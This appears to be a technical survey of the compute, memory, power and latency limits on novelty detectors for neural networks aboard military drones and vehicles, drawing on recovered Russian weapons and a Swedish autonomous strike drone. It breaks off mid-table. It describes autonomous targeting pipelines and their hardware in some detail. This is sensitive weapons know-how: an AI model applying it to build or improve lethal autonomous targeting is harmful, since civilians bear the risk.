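# Compute, power and latency limits on novelty detection aboard drones, munitions and military vehicles

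## What a novelty detector does and what an onboard computer allows

A novelty detector measures, at runtime, how closely each new input to a neural network, such as a frame from a drone's camera, resembles the network's training data. It flags inputs that differ too much from that data, so that the rest of the system can discount the network's predictions. Most papers call these inputs out-of-distribution, or OOD, because they come from a different distribution than the training data. Anomaly detection and open-set recognition are closely related problems, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers them together.

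A drone or munition that has to work without a radio link must run its neural networks on a computer it carries. Size, weight and power (SWaP) limit that computer, and the novelty detector has to share it with the network it monitors (the monitored network) and all other onboard software. Several of the best-known detectors run extra networks, or run one network many times, so they can require more resources than the computer has available.

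### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Take a classifier that engineers have trained on pictures of tanks, trucks and cars. During a flight the camera picks up a wheeled rocket launcher, a type absent from the training pictures. The classifier has no output for "none of these". Its last layer produces one number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f into percentages that add up to 100:

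confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / (sum of exp(f_r) over all classes r)

Suppose the launcher's wheels and long cab produce logits of 6 for truck, 2 for tank and 1 for car. Softmax then gives truck 98%. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 also give 98%, because only the differences between logits matter. A picture with strong truck features and a picture with faint ones can therefore get the same confidence, as long as truck's logit exceeds the others by the same margins. The percentage compares the known classes with one another and doesn't measure how far the picture is from the training data.

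*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100%. ReLU networks are a common kind whose units pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. Once α is large enough, the scaled input stays in one region, so the logits become αVx + a and the gaps between them grow linearly with α. Doubling the gaps in the launcher example raises the confidence in "truck" from 98% to 99.96%. The proof requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, which is a mild condition.

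The proof requires inputs that can grow without bound. Because pixel values are bounded, Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply directly to images. It is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting results on camera frames. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one output class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. This is only a partial remedy, because a novel object can be close to the training data, as a rocket launcher on a truck chassis is to pictures of trucks.

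### The score and the threshold

A novelty detector computes a separate score S(x) for each input x and flags x when S(x) reaches a threshold τ. *Timing Performance Benchmarking of Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms* (Luan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this convention, in which a higher score means a more novel input. Engineers typically choose τ so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. This requires only familiar data, which helps because no one has a representative sample of unanticipated vehicles. The simplest S(x) is one minus the softmax confidence, but it has the weakness described above. Luan and colleagues note that the confidence ranges of familiar and novel inputs often overlap.

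The 95% convention causes more problems in flight than in a benchmark. At 30 frames a second, flagging 5% of familiar frames produces an average of 1.5 false flags every second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the false flags would probably arrive in bursts. A designer can raise the threshold and miss more novel vehicles, or wait for several flags in a row and lose time. The designer also has to decide how the system responds to a flag. It might pass the frame to an operator, consult another sensor, or withhold the class label from the software that would act on it.

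### Kinds of novelty

The launcher is a new kind of object, whereas a truck seen through fog or by a failing sensor is a familiar object seen badly. The classifier may well still label the truck correctly, but it has no correct label for the launcher. A detector that flags every foggy frame therefore switches off a classifier that might still be useful, while one that ignores fog lets through the errors that fog causes. A single score cannot distinguish a new object from a degraded view, and the two can occur together, as when a launcher is seen through fog.

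Novel inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly do not. In one of the benchmarks that Luan and colleagues ran, the training set was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The near-OOD sets contained photographs of other things, and the far-OOD sets included handwritten digits, house numbers and surface textures. An unfamiliar vehicle on a battlefield is a near-OOD case, so good far-OOD results are weak evidence that a drone's detector would catch it.

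### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Two measures recur in the literature, and ten scores are enough to compute both. Suppose a detector gives five familiar vehicles the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, where the 0.60 is for a truck half hidden by dust. It gives five frames of launchers the scores 0.25, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

AUROC is the probability that a random novel input scores above a random familiar one. Pairing each of the five launchers with each of the five familiar vehicles gives 25 pairs. The launcher at 0.25 outscores three familiar vehicles, the one at 0.55 outscores four, and the other three each outscore all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 pairs, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

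FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, so a lower figure is better. With only five familiar vehicles, letting four pass would be just 80%, so the threshold has to let all five pass and must sit just above 0.60. Two launchers, at 0.25 and 0.55, fall below the threshold, so the detector wrongly accepts them and the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

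The dusty truck affects the FPR95 much more than the AUROC. If it had scored 0.35, the AUROC would have risen only from 0.88 to 0.92, but the FPR95 would have halved to 20%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a fielded system uses only one, and a few familiar frames with unusual scores can determine that threshold.

Both measures also leave out how rare novel inputs are. If a detector has an FPR95 of 40% and one frame in a thousand shows a novel vehicle, the detector raises about 50 false flags and, on average, 0.6 true ones per thousand frames, so roughly one flag in eighty is correct.

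### Three classes of computer

A microcontroller is a single chip that combines a processor with a little memory. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical one as having about 128 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash (permanent storage), and running on milliwatts or less. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) covers chips with 2 KB of working memory, or even 512 bytes, while STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6 series* page lists 4.2 MB and a built-in accelerator for neural networks.

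A single-board computer is a complete general-purpose computer on one circuit board. The current Raspberry Pi 5 has a four-core processor and comes with 1 to 16 GB of memory. Neural networks usually run on the ordinary processor cores unless the builder attaches an accelerator chip.

Embedded GPU modules add a graphics processor, whose many parallel units suit neural-network arithmetic. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin family is the main example. The company's larger Jetson Thor modules have up to 128 GB of memory and draw 40 to 130 W. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a Jetson Orin Nano 2 that needs 40% less power for the same performance in its 15-watt mode, but does not expect to sell it until the first half of 2027.

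| Class | Example | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32F746 | 320 KB, plus 1 MB flash | on-chip | milliwatts |
| Microcontroller with accelerator | STM32N6 | 4.2 MB | on-chip | 0.8–1.2 W in one test |
| Single-board computer | Raspberry Pi 5 | 1–16 GB | about 17 GB/s | about 12 W at peak |
| Embedded GPU module | Jetson Orin Nano | 4–8 GB | 51–102 GB/s | 7–25 W |
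| Embedded GPU module | Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 15–60 W |

The classes are not sharply divided. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) puts single-board computers and embedded GPUs into one tier of 5 to 25 W. The power figures for the larger boards come from their makers and describe commercial products on a bench, not computers inside a hot vehicle or a sealed airframe.

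### Four budgets

A detector's most obvious demand on an onboard computer is arithmetic. Nearly all of a neural network's work is multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Chipmakers advertise peak speeds in operations per second and usually count each MAC as two operations. These peaks are a poor guide to real speed. *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno, 2026) reports running the same network, of 336 million MACs, on three low-power chips, which took 13.7, 14.3 and 42.1 milliseconds. The fastest chip, the STM32N6, has an advertised peak of 600 billion operations per second. At that speed it would have run the network in 1.1 milliseconds, a twelfth of the measured time.

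Memory imposes limits on both capacity and bandwidth. On a microcontroller, the capacity limit is usually reached first. Le and colleagues report that MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, needs 1.7 MB of working memory even with 8-bit numbers, while the STM32F746 has 320 KB. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) lists working memory of between 76 KB and 254 KB for three far smaller networks. The largest would not fit on a typical 128 KB chip, and the smallest would leave about 50 KB for all other software, including any novelty detector. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) warns that exceeding the available memory can cause silent failures and unstable behaviour.

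Larger boards have more than enough memory, so memory bandwidth matters more than capacity. The processor must fetch the network's weights from memory on each forward pass. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 102 MB of weights. Reading them once takes at least 1 millisecond on the better Jetson Orin Nano, at 102 GB/s, and about 6 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, at 17 GB/s. These times don't include any arithmetic.

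Energy is power multiplied by time, so a fast chip can still use more energy than a slow one. In the three-chip test, the STM32N6 drew 0.8 to 1.2 W, which works out at 11 to 16 millijoules per image. The slowest chip, the GAP9, took three times as long but used only about 2 millijoules. Nearly all the energy a processor draws turns into heat, which must be removed. Raspberry Pi's *Introducing* post for the Pi 5 recommends an active cooler for running the bare board under continuous heavy load without throttling, the automatic slowdown that protects a hot processor.

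The other three budgets all affect how long each frame takes to process. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. In timings that Le and colleagues collected, a Jetson Orin Nano needs 22 milliseconds to run YOLOv8s, a small network that finds and labels objects. Tracking, navigation and the novelty detector must share the remaining 11. A novelty detector that required a second forward pass of YOLOv8s would bring the total to 44 milliseconds, which is over the limit. The next larger version, YOLOv8m, exceeds the limit by itself, at 50 milliseconds. If heat forced the processor to cut its clock speed by a third, and running time rose in proportion, YOLOv8s would take up the full 33 milliseconds. Processing every second frame doubles the time available, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second then covers 1.3 metres between processed frames instead of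 0.7.

These timings come from civilian tests on everyday photographs. They should carry over to a military drone with the same board and software better than accuracy figures do, because running time depends mostly on the network and image size and only slightly on what the picture shows. The timings could still differ on the drone, mainly because of its cooling and power supply.

### Why throughput is not latency

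Throughput is the number of frames a computer finishes per second, and latency is the time from a frame's arrival to its result. Testers often report throughput as an average time per image, which can be mistaken for latency. Graphics processors work most efficiently on many images at once, so testers time a whole batch and divide by the number of images. Luan and colleagues did this on a Jetson Nano, with batches of 128 images of digits or 32 photographs. A drone's camera needs about a second to collect 32 frames, so the oldest would be about a second old before processing began. The drone therefore has to process frames one at a time, which usually takes longer per frame than the batch average.

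Some frames can also miss the limit even when the average is well within it. If 95 of every 100 frames take 25 milliseconds and the other five take 60, the mean is about 27 milliseconds, but 5% of frames are late.

Delays aboard can be much longer than an advertised frame rate suggests. The maker of the Hailo-8 accelerator reports that it runs the smallest YOLOv8 network at 1,036 frames a second, or about 1 millisecond a frame, with a desktop processor as host. Le and colleagues compare this with a separate test of the same chip on a Raspberry Pi 5, where a frame took 76 milliseconds. They attribute such slowdowns to the host, which must prepare each image, send it to the accelerator and sort through the resulting detections. At 76 milliseconds, the system is more than two frames behind the camera before a novelty detector starts.

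## Computers observed aboard drones, missiles and vehicles

Most public knowledge of the computers in military drones comes from wreckage. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU) takes apart Russian weapons and publishes lists of their components, partly to help Ukraine's partners block their supply. A few developers have also described their own systems. The computers include commercial single-board computers and embedded GPU modules that civilian robotics firms also use.

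### Recovered Russian weapons

In 2025, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU) examined the V2U, a Russian strike drone. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency's finding that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. The drone's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module. In August 2026 the DIU announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile. *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) suggests only that the missile may use AI.

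Jetson Orin modules vary widely in memory and power, so the family name alone gives only a rough range for each. One Orin NX computer sold for drones has 16 GB of memory, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *STRIKE O edge computing for UAVs autonomous systems*.

Other Russian drones carry cheaper boards. heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4* covers the DIU's examination of a Geran-3, a jet-powered attack drone that crashed largely intact. The Raspberry Pi 4 was part of a unit called the "tracker", and the DIU did not say which sensors it uses. The board could run a small neural network slowly, or might not run one at all. The drone also contained several microcontrollers, but the findings do not connect them to a neural network.

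A Ukrainian battalion commander found an Orange Pi 5 computer in a captured FPV drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching its camera feed. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* lists the board as having an eight-core processor and 4 GB of memory. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and locks on, and the computer then guides it the rest of the way, even if jamming or the radio horizon cuts the link. Such software may only have to follow a patch of the image without recognising what it shows. If so, the drone has no classifier for a novelty detector to monitor.

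### The Zaporizhzhia strike

In July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone with a Jetson Orin module killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware article, draws on a New York Times investigation that cites Ukrainian air defence commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Operators launched the drone towards a petrol station. Onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then chose the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

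A novelty detector on the target-recognition network would probably not have prevented these deaths. According to investigators, the drone hit a building on the way to a target of the kind it was looking for, which points to a failure of navigation or obstacle avoidance. Investigators could read the terrain images that the drones use for visual navigation, and the code that lists which classes of object to attack, because the modules they recovered from this attack and from test drones had no encryption. The Jetson therefore handles at least visual navigation and target recognition, and a novelty detector would have to share it with both.

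### A Swedish strike drone

In September 2026, Downing reported in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* on a Swedish drone that picks and bombs targets without human input. Amir (2026) added in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. Scaleout, which developed the drone's AI, gives the most detailed description in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026).

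YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest network in its family, looks for vehicles in each camera frame and outputs a class, a bounding box and a confidence for each one. The software then estimates how far away the vehicle is from the size of the box and the known dimensions of that class:

distance = focal length × real size / size in the image

The drone averages the estimates from successive frames, giving more weight to confident detections. It then ranks the targets and steers towards the highest-ranked one. If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and resumes the pursuit once it detects the target again with confidence above a threshold.

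An unfamiliar vehicle could cause errors at several of these steps. If the network labelled a 6-metre truck as a 12-metre missile launcher, the distance estimate would be twice the true distance, and the ranking would treat the truck as a launcher. If the network also gave that label a high confidence score, as networks can on novel inputs, the averaging would give the wrong estimate extra weight.

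Scaleout set a limit of 30 milliseconds for processing each frame, and reports that the system took about that long throughout a demonstration at −18 °C, where cooling was easier than it would be in summer. At 30 frames a second, this leaves about 3 milliseconds per frame for a novelty detector if the processor is busy for all 30. Scaleout does not report the processor's load, but it may well be idle for some of that time. In the civilian timings that Le and colleagues collected, the larger YOLOv8s took only 22 milliseconds on the same module, so part of the 30 is probably spent capturing and preparing images.

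InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes a January 2026 test in which the drone ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by and the radio link stayed up throughout, so the test did not show how the drone behaves when it is cut off. Scaleout lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, so the engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of these. The two accounts also name different airframes, so they may not describe the same flight.

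### No public evidence of a novelty detector

There is no public evidence that any of these weapons carries a novelty detector. Scaleout describes its software in the most detail, and it mentions no checks other than confidence scores and thresholds. The company acknowledges that camouflage and new target classes will make the network less accurate. To correct this, ground stations retrain the network on data from the field and share the updated model with other units. This helps on later flights, but not on the flight when a drone first encounters a new type of vehicle.

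*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that military AI needs to assess its own confidence continuously, and to switch to a cautious behaviour that its designers specified in advance when confidence or the radio link fails. The paper gives no example of a weapon that can do this.

The lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that no such detector exists. Developers have good reasons to keep monitoring software secret, and a component list would not reveal a novelty detector, which is software that can run on the existing computer. The unencrypted Molniya modules are a better source of evidence. The Tom's Hardware report on them mentions maps and target classes but no novelty check, though a news report could easily omit one.

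Recovered hardware is much better evidence of the upper limit on computing than of how much capacity is spare. If a drone has an Orange Pi 5 with 4 GB of memory, its software cannot use more than 4 GB. Measuring how much of that memory is free, and how much processor time remains after guidance and navigation, would require a working copy of the software.

### A thermal-imaging detector for ground vehicles

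*A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (Perreault, Ahmad and Czuboka, 2023), by engineers at the defence company Thales, describes a design to help crews of ground vehicles spot people, vehicles and drones on thermal cameras. Running a large network on every high-resolution frame would take too much power and memory. Instead, a conventional motion-detection algorithm looks for warm spots that move over three successive frames, and a small neural network then classifies only the patches of image around those spots.

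The engineers shrank the network by removing 70% of its filters and training what remained to imitate the original. It occupies about 1 MB, and the whole pipeline draws less than 6 W and runs at up to 20 frames a second. The power figure is for a version that recognises only people, which had an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of targets found with the share of detections that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) The version for all three target types scored 0.79, and the engineers give no power figure for it.

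*MITE-Net* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to find people in the sea from civilian rescue drones. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older embedded GPU module, the system processed 4K video at 30 frames a second and drew 3.19 W. A version of YOLOv8 Nano adapted for small objects processed fewer than five frames a second, which was far too slow even without a novelty detector. MITE-Net performed poorly over cluttered city scenes, where its motion stage handled the background poorly.

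Neither system includes a novelty detector. A detector attached to the small network would receive only the patches that the motion stage passes on, so it would miss an unfamiliar vehicle parked with a cold engine. But checking a few small patches should take far less computation than checking a whole frame.

### Which limit comes first on each platform

Propulsion usually takes far more power than computing, but the ratio varies greatly between platforms. The table compares three aircraft with a Jetson Orin Nano at its maximum of 25 W.

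| Aircraft | Propulsion power | 25 W as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg quadcopter, hovering | about 350 W (calculated) | 7% |
| V2U, electric | about 750 W (estimated) | 3% |
| Geran-2, piston engine | about 37,000 W | 0.07% |

The Geran-2 figure is its engine's power, which heise online gives as 50 metric horsepower. The V2U figure of 750 W is a rougher estimate and includes the electronics. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a 34 amp-hour battery and a flight time of up to an hour, which means an average current of about 34 amps. The estimate assumes a six-cell lithium battery at 22.2 volts. With four cells, it would be about 500 W.

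The quadcopter figure comes from the standard formula for the least power a hovering rotor needs:

power = thrust^1.5 / √(2 × air density × rotor area)

Four 7-inch propellers have a combined area of 0.099 square metres, and holding up 2 kg takes 19.6 newtons of thrust. The formula gives a hovering power of 176 W, or about 350 W if half the battery's power is lost in the motors and propellers. A computer and heat sink weighing 100 grams would add 5% to the drone's mass and nearly 8% to its hovering power, or about 27 W, which is slightly more than the computer itself draws. On a small quadcopter, weight is therefore likely to be the first limit on the choice of computer. A novelty detector that fits on the existing computer adds no weight, and its first limit is time per frame.

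On a cheap expendable drone, the first limit is more likely to be price. Militarnyi puts the Orange Pi 5 at $120 to $150, a third of the cost of an ordinary FPV drone. Price matters much less on the Geran-3, whose jet engine alone reportedly costs over $10,000, but its speed is a bigger problem. Heise online reports a speed of 370 km/h, at which the drone travels 3.4 metres between frames at 30 frames a second. If its software waits for flags on three more frames before reacting, it travels about 10 metres in that time.

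An armoured vehicle has a large engine and room for a bigger computer. UST Media reported in 2023 on a rugged military computer with a Jetson AGX Orin and 32 or 64 GB of memory. A detector inside a camera housing has much less power and memory available, which is why Perreault and colleagues aimed for a few watts and under 2 MB. In a vehicle with a large computer, the crew's attention may be a tighter limit than the hardware. Six cameras running at 30 frames a second, each with a detector that flags 5% of familiar frames, would produce nine false flags every second.

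### Why a ground station cannot do the check

Delay and jamming both favour checking images for novelty aboard the drone rather than sending them to a larger computer at a ground station or in the cloud. Xu and colleagues note that rescue drones have often relied on ground stations for heavy processing, but that the need for immediate responses is moving it on board. For weapons, jamming is a stronger reason. Sofia and colleagues warn that jamming or terrain can cut military links for seconds to hours. A drone travelling at 20 metres a second flies 100 metres during a five-second outage. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack flew in a group of about six without emitting any radio traffic, so a ground station could not have checked their images.

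Delay is a problem even when the link works. The drone has to send the data and get the result back in whatever time the onboard network leaves before the next frame. Sending uncompressed frames of 640 by 640 pixels would take about 295 megabits a second. Compression would reduce this greatly, but heavy compression blurs the image and could make a familiar vehicle look novel. Designers also have to decide how the drone should treat a missing reply. Sofia and colleagues point out that some communication protocols fail without warning, and a drone that treated a missing reply as an all-clear would lose its protection with no sign of a fault.

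SecDOOD, a novelty detector for video, illustrates how much cloud-assisted detection depends on the link to the cloud. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation*, designed it for devices too weak to train a network themselves. The device runs a fixed network that turns each video clip into numerical features, then encrypts the most informative half of the feature channels and sends them to the cloud. There, a second network computes parameters for a small classifier without decrypting the features. The device receives and decrypts these parameters, then runs the classifier and its novelty check.

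Li and colleagues tested SecDOOD on videos of human actions, such as sports and kitchen tasks. In the near-OOD test on the UCF101 collection, it wrongly accepted 7.5% of novel clips at the 95% threshold, compared with 12.1% for the best method that trained on the device. On Kinetics-600, a larger and more varied collection, it wrongly accepted 62%.

SecDOOD would not suit a drone under jamming because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes a stable cloud connection. A drone could keep using the last parameters it received, but these would be fitted to what it saw before the link failed. SecDOOD also cuts computation to a third of what training on the device would require, but this saving matters little for a drone, whose operators can do the training before take-off. The computationally heavy feature network still runs on board, and encryption and decryption raise the device's total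 operations to 16% above those of ordinary inference.

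## Calculated cost of ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are two of the best-known ways to estimate how reliable a network's prediction is. Both produce several predictions for the same input and treat disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. Each prediction normally requires its own forward pass, which is a problem for a drone that must do all its checking on board.

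### How the two methods work

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that perform the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended five. The networks share a design and train on the full training set, but each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. These two differences were enough to produce useful variety. Giving each network its own random sample of the training data made the results worse.

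In flight, every member of the ensemble processes each frame, and the software averages the percentages that the members give to each class k:

average p(k) = [p_1(k) + p_2(k) + ... + p_M(k)] / M

The members of an ensemble tend to agree on familiar vehicles because training pushed them all towards the same answers. They were not trained on an unfamiliar rocket launcher, so one member might favour "truck" and another "tank".

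Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The software runs the same frame through the network T times, with a new random selection of units switched off each time, and averages the T predictions. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all plausible settings of a network's weights instead of relying on one.

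A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining for Monte Carlo dropout, but engineers have to add dropout to networks that lack it. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) added it to YOLOv8x, the largest network in the YOLOv8 family, and trained the altered layers for 20 passes through the training data. After shorter training, the network tolerated dropout rates of only about 1%, which were too low to be practical.

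### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

The average prediction does not show whether the members disagree. Suppose two four-member ensembles classify a picture as either a truck or a tank.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | 50% truck, 50% tank | 90% truck, 10% tank |
| Members 3 and 4 | 50% truck, 50% tank | 10% truck, 90% tank |
| Average prediction | 50% truck, 50% tank | 50% truck, 50% tank |
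| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −(sum over all classes of p(k) × log₂ p(k))

With two classes, it ranges from 0 bits, when one class has 100%, to 1 bit for an even split. Both averages in the table have the maximum entropy, but for different reasons. Every member of ensemble A is undecided, as might happen with a familiar vehicle in thick dust. The members of ensemble B are confident but contradict each other, which is more typical of a novel object. Subtracting the members' own entropy isolates the disagreement, and the result is the mutual information:

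mutual information = H(average p) − average of H(p_m) over the members

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the same formula for dropout passes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines mutual information as how much we would learn about the network's weights from the true label. Learning that the vehicle was a truck would be evidence for members 1 and 2 of ensemble B over the other two, but it would not help us choose between the members of ensemble A, which all gave the same answer.

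Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement slightly differently, by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member's prediction from the average prediction. For an ensemble of M members, this sum is always M times the mutual information, so the two measures rank inputs in the same order.

Mutual information fails to detect novel inputs that all members confidently misclassify in the same way. If every member assigned the launcher a 98% probability of being a truck, the mutual information would be zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, and the members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. A launcher on a truck chassis could cause a similar error. Disagreement can also shrink as the members get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates this with random forests, which average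 the predictions of many decision trees. The forests disagreed less when each had more trees.

### Multiplying the cost

If one network has W weights and uses C operations and E joules per frame, an ensemble of M members needs M × W weights, M × C operations and M × E joules. Monte Carlo dropout with T passes needs T × C operations and T × E joules, but stores only W weights. Running the members or passes one after another also multiplies the time per frame by M for the ensemble or T for dropout.

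The table applies this to a network that takes 20 milliseconds per frame, on a drone flying at 30 metres a second.

| Method | Weights stored | Operations and energy | Time per frame | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1× | 1× | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5× | 5× | 100 ms | 3 m |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | 1× | 20× | 400 ms | 12 m |

To check every frame at 30 frames a second, the drone would need three such processors for the ensemble and twelve for dropout. An armoured vehicle might have room for three, but a small quadcopter probably would not.

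The software could instead check only some of the frames. The network's normal pass leaves 13 of the 33 milliseconds between frames free, and the other four members of the ensemble need 80 milliseconds. Spread over the free time, they could check every sixth frame, or one every 6 metres. Twenty extra dropout passes would take up the free time of 30 frames, allowing one check every 30 metres. Both figures assume no other software uses the processor.

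These ratios are the same for civilian and military computers, but the number of passes is partly a matter of choice. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Going from five networks to ten doubles the computation but lowers the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Going from one to five has a larger benefit, since the extra computation makes the classifier noticeably more accurate as well as producing a novelty score.

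Dropout tends to require more passes than an ensemble. When the passes differ only slightly, the mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of their percentages, and a few samples give a poor estimate of a variance. If the percentages follow a bell curve, the typical relative error with T passes is √(2/(T − 1)), which is 71% for five passes, 32% for twenty and 14% for a hundred. A five-member ensemble has the same sampling error as five dropout passes, but separately trained networks usually differ more than dropout passes do, so a novel input can still stand out.

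Estimates of how many passes are enough vary widely. Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori (2024), in *Tiny Deep Ensemble*, put the usual number at about 100. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, treats 30 as the minimum for a related method that draws random weights. Müller and colleagues tried 5 to 20 passes and found that the number had only a minor effect. But they scored detections by the entropy of the average prediction, so their result may not hold for mutual information.

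### What the multiplication leaves out

Gal and Ghahramani say that the passes can run at the same time, so T passes take no longer than one. This requires a processor with enough idle capacity. If one frame occupies a quarter of a graphics processor, four passes fit into the time of one, and twenty take 100 milliseconds instead of the 400 they would take one after another. Twenty passes still take at least 320 milliseconds if one frame occupies 80% of the processor. Running passes together doesn't reduce the total arithmetic. Twenty passes use somewhat less than twenty times the energy of one, because the processor draws its fixed power for a shorter time.

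Ordinary processor cores usually have less idle capacity. Klein timed LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, on the Cortex-A72, the core used in the Raspberry Pi 4. One network took 8.17 milliseconds to process a batch of 128 images, and a ten-member ensemble took 81.69 milliseconds, almost exactly ten times as long.

Dropout can spend less time than an ensemble reading weights from memory. An ensemble of five networks has to read five sets of weights. For ResNet-50, that takes at least 5 milliseconds on the better Jetson Orin Nano and about 30 on the Raspberry Pi 5, compared with 1 and 6 for a single set. Twenty dropout passes can share one reading of the weights if they run as a batch, but need 20 readings if they run separately. However, the batch needs working memory for up to 20 sets of intermediate results, which a microcontroller is unlikely to have.

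Dropout also requires generating random numbers. A layer with 64 channels of 80 × 80 values needs 409,600 random decisions per pass if dropout acts on individual values, but only 64 if it switches off whole channels. Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, used whole-channel dropout on the ordinary processor cores of a Jetson Nano. Three dropout passes took 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.7 for three separate networks, so the overhead was small. Ahmed and colleagues warn that dropout circuits on specialised chips take up area and add delay.

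Software can be a bigger obstacle than generating random numbers. Before deployment, engineers usually convert a network into a fixed sequence of operations for a particular chip, and the conversion tools commonly delete dropout because it has no effect in normal use. Müller and colleagues had to modify two software frameworks to keep the full list of class percentages, which the frameworks normally discard. They also needed an extra step to combine the results, and a count of the network's operations does not include it. Each pass of an object detector produces its own set of boxes, so the software must work out which boxes show the same object before it can compare their labels.

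Repeated passes also make the processor hotter. If a module draws 15 W when busy and 5 W when idle, it averages 11 W when running a network for 20 of every 33 milliseconds, and 15 W when extra passes fill the remaining time. Batching the passes can also raise peak power, because more of the chip is active at once. If heat or the power limit forced a one-third cut in clock speed, the five-member ensemble would take 150 milliseconds instead of 100.

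### Repeating only the last layers

If dropout acts only in the last few layers, the earlier layers produce the same result on every pass. The software can compute that result once, store it and repeat only the rest:

total time = time for the early layers + T × time for the last layers

If the early layers of the 20-millisecond network take 18 milliseconds and the last layers take 2, twenty passes take 18 + 20 × 2 = 58 milliseconds instead of 400. The drone flies 1.7 metres in that time instead of 12. Twenty passes still don't fit in the 33 milliseconds between frames, but seven would, at 32 milliseconds.

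Rock and colleagues tested the idea on a network that outlines people in images of 640 by 640 pixels, using three passes.

| Method | Time per image | Overlap with the true outline | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
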